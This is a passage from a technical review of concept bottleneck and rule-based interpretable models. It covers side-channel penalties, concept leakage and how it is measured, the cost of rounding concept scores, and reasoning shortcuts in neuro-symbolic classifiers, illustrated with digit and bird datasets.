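Debot and Marra tested five models, including DCR and CMR, on sums of handwritten digits and on CelebA. For CelebA, the models used the other attributes to predict whether a person is male, young or attractive. All models rounded their concepts, so any extra information had to come through the side channel.

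Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the concepts were sufficient and the task predictor was flexible enough to do without a side channel. To raise the scores, Debot and Marra added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the difference between the two modes' predictions. Models with a neural network as task predictor then reached high accuracy on digit sums while hardly using the side channel. DCR and CMR, however, were either very accurate but fully dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate.

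For DCR, the reason is that a single fixed rule can't express a sum that several pairs of digits produce. CMR can store enough rules, but it didn't learn a set that works without the selector. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree and let it learn three more, its accuracy and SIS were both nearly perfect. The selector was therefore compensating for poor rules, and training this version of CMR didn't require better ones as long as its predictions were right. Debot and Marra had also turned off CMR's preference for rules that describe typical examples, so the standard version might have learned better rules.

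The penalty also made models respond better to corrected concepts. It worked better than randomly switching off the side channel during training, a technique inspired by Kalampalikis and colleagues.

Readability improved most clearly in a model with a linear task predictor. On CelebA, its accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty shifted many of the model's largest weights for "young" from unnamed side-channel neurons to concepts such as grey hair. Debot and Marra leave the penalty's effect on learned rules for future work.

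### Leakage: scores that carry more than their names

A concept predictor might give "black wing" a score of about 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores correctly indicate a black wing, but a task predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart, which is called leakage. A printed rule for crows would contain "black wing", but a reader could not tell from it that the network had used the exact score.

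Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. To measure the excess, they withheld some attributes N from the concept set and tested how much the model's internal scores Z reveal about them beyond the true concepts C:

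leakage = [ H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z) ] / H(N)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0% if the scores add no information about an attribute, and 100% if the concepts give no information about the attribute but the scores remove all uncertainty about it.

Two of the datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, show simple objects, and the task is to name the object's shape from concepts that describe other properties, such as its size. All figures are percentages:

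| | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR10 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, network without concepts | 35.0 | 45.5 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Leakage, CBM | 28.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Leakage, Minimal CBM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy, CBM | 99.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| Accuracy, CBM with rounded concepts | 24.2 | 29.7 | 68.9 | 75.5 | 89.9 |
| Accuracy, Minimal CBM | 24.9 | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

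(The rounded model is an autoregressive CBM, which also predicts each concept with the help of earlier ones.)

The most striking evidence comes from the simple objects, where the CBM named almost every shape correctly although its concepts contain very little information about shape. When Almudévar and colleagues rounded the concepts to block leakage, accuracy fell to 24% and 30%. Their own remedy, which blocks leakage in a different way, had nearly the same effect, so most of the original accuracy must have come from leakage.

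The low leakage on birds is less reassuring. If the labels are the usual species-level ones, the concepts the model keeps may already determine the species and therefore the withheld attributes. The measure can't detect leaked information that also follows from those concepts.

The remedy, called a *Minimal CBM*, adds a penalty that pulls each internal score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two birds with black wings should then get the same score for that concept, whatever their species. With the strongest penalty, concept accuracy on birds fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. The penalty also made corrections more reliable. In ordinary CBMs, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error, because overwriting a score also removed the leaked information that the task predictor relied on.

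On CIFAR10, however, even the strongest penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is difficult when images vary a lot. They did not test rule-based task predictors, but an entropy-based network or a LogicCBM that takes soft scores as input is also vulnerable to leakage.

#### Finding leakage with decision trees

Ragkousis and Parbhoo confine leakage to parts of a model where users can see it. They first train a decision tree on the true yes-or-no labels, so it can't use leaked information. They then train a small additional tree at each endpoint, which may use the soft scores of the concepts on the path to that endpoint. Because both trees have the same minimum number of examples per endpoint, the additional tree can split a group further only if the scores contain information that the labels don't.

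In one example, the main tree can't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The additional tree separates them by checking whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" is at least 70%.

They measure leakage by how much such a split reduces the uncertainty about the class. Suppose an endpoint contains 50 birds from each of two species, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the split creates one group with 40 birds of the first species and 10 of the second, and another group with 10 and 40, the uncertainty in each group is 0.72 bits, so the leakage is 0.28 bits.

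Ragkousis and Parbhoo tried this on the digits 6, 8 and 9, using length, thickness and width as concepts. With scores from a separately trained concept predictor, they found leakage of up to 0.23 bits at three of 15 endpoints. With jointly trained scores, they found up to 0.97 bits at six endpoints.

Their definition counts everything beyond the yes-or-no label as leakage, which may be too strict. A 70% score for a solid breast pattern could mean the breast is mostly solid, and a birdwatcher might use that information too. The tree shows where a model uses such information, but a person has to judge whether it fits the concept's name.

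#### What rounding costs

Rounding turns 0.91 and 0.97 into the same 1, so it removes this kind of leakage and also brings the network closer to its Boolean rule. Ragkousis and Parbhoo measured the effect on the accuracy of the entropy-based network, in percent:

| What the network learned from | Concepts at test time | Digits | Birds | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concept labels | Rounded | 46.31 | 56.07 | 82.65 |
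| True concept labels | Soft | 45.10 | 53.74 | 82.55 |
| Predicted scores | Soft | 52.26 | 65.23 | 83.34 |
| Jointly trained scores | Soft | 98.17 | 72.26 | 83.74 |

(The joint results are for the lowest weight on the concept error.)

If the network has learned from true concept labels, rounding the predicted concept scores at test time slightly improves accuracy. Accuracy is higher only when the network trains on soft scores. Some of that gain may be legitimate, because a network trained on predicted scores can also learn to correct for the concept predictor's typical mistakes. Training on rounded predictions, as Debot and Marra do, keeps this benefit while preventing the network from using small differences between scores.

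The jointly trained digit network is an extreme case. It recognised 98% of digits from its scores for attributes such as thickness and slant, but only 46% when those scores were rounded. Joint training also lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 83%, so the scores had come to describe the attributes less accurately while predicting the digit better. Any rule over these concepts would misrepresent how the network recognises digits.

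Rounding loses little accuracy when the concepts nearly determine the class, as with the patients here or the animals in the experiments of Almudévar and colleagues. When the loss is large, most of the lost accuracy probably didn't come from the named concepts. Rounding can't correct a concept that has the wrong meaning. If a concept predictor recognises the species and outputs its typical attributes, "black wing" will be exactly 1 for a crow whose wing is hidden.

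### Reasoning shortcuts

A model can apply a correct rule to concepts that don't have their intended meanings. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a model that fits the class labels as well as possible without recovering the true concepts.

Suppose a model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. It has the correct rule but no labels for the individual digits. It could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still get every answer right. Given a 7 and a 4, the user would see a correct rule and a correct answer, but the digits would appear as "1 + 0".

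In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) tested DeepProbLog, a system that reasons with rules supplied by people, on this task. Its answers had an F1 score of 0.99, but its digit predictions scored only 0.43. On a task with images of simple objects, the corresponding scores were 0.99 and 0.25. The supplied rules were correct in both cases, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

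A model that learns its rule as well as its concepts can go wrong in many more ways. For the digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one.

Predicting the sum itself allows no shortcuts when the model reads each digit separately, and even an ordinary CBM trained without concept labels learned the right digits on this task. DCR's success on it is therefore weak evidence that DCR would find the intended concepts on other tasks without concept labels.

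Concept labels prevent the model from misreading the digits, but the learned rule can still be wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. In terms of two yes-or-no concepts, the model faced this truth table:

| First digit odd (a) | Second digit odd (b) | Sum odd | In the training data | a ∧ ¬b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
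| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

The correct rule is exclusive OR, but "first digit odd AND second digit even" fits the training data equally well and is shorter. With labels for every digit, the CBM had an F1 score of 0.97 on the kinds of pairs seen in training and only 0.40 on the kind left out. The second score rose to 0.97 only when training also included examples that linked the true digits directly to the answer.

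All the rule-learning systems face this risk, because rare combinations of concepts may be missing from their training data. The entropy-based network's extraction procedure treats missing combinations as "no", so it would print a ∧ ¬b here whatever the network does with the missing pairs.

Several common remedies, such as training the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, didn't improve the concepts or the rules on the odd-or-even task. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to treat altered versions of an image alike, stopped models from merging different digits into one. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* proposes using one labelled image per digit as an anchor, which would rule out reading a 7 as a 1. The labelled images would not help with the missing pairs, where the model can read every digit correctly and still learn the wrong rule.
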